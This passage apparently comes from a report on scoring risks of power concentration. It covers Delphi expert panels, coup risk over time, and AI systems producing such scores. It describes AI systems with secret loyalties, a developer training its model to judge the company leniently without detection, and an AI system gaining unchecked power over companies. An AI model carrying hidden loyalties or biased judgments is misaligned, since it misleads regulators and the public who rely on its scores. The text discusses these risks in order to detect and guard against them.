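Kim and colleagues suggest the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own until the answers are stable. Anonymity helps stop prominent experts from swaying the rest. But once experts have seen the summary, their answers are no longer independent, so the organisers should calculate kappa from the first round. High agreement may also mean only that the experts relied on the same company documents.

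Sudden seizures of power are harder to include in the ranking because a government's ordinary record might reveal none of the risk factors. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* lists three: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone seize power.

Suppose the resident's product is 0.128, and each year there is a 1% chance of a coup that would permanently raise it to 0.8. Her expected score after one year is 0.135. After 30 years, the chance that a coup has happened is 26%, and her expected score is 0.303. An assessor who scores one year at a time will miss most of the danger.

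The assessor should report the risk of seizure separately, starting with how many people would have to cooperate. Stead and Hobbs note that rulers have relied on generals and officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could replace those people. If a minister once needed 200 analysts to run a cyber campaign and now needs two, the risk has probably grown even if the law hasn't changed.

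### Letting an AI system apply the score

An AI system could read far more contracts, court records and policy changes than a human assessor. Before anyone relied on its scores, they would have to match those of independent human assessors, on cases the system had not seen, about as closely as the assessors' scores match each other. Running the same model several times wouldn't replace this check, because the copies would probably make the same mistakes.

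The system should cite evidence for each answer so that people can check it, and give a wide range when evidence is missing. Testers could swap the names of two companies in otherwise identical files. If the enforcement score changed, the system would be relying on the companies' reputations. Testers could also add a withdrawn policy to a file to see whether the system treats it as still in force.

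Ownership is a harder problem, because the most capable models belong to some of the companies that the system would score. A company could train its model to judge the company leniently, and outsiders might not detect this. Assessors could compare scores from several developers' models and from an open-weight model running on their own hardware, and investigate any differences.

The system could also come to hold power itself. Lazar suggests that an AI system very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect them, could act otherwise and is not under anyone else's effective control. A system that only drafted scores for a regulator would not meet those conditions. A system that automatically froze companies' licences might meet them if officials had stopped checking its decisions. An assessor would then have to score the system's power over those companies too.
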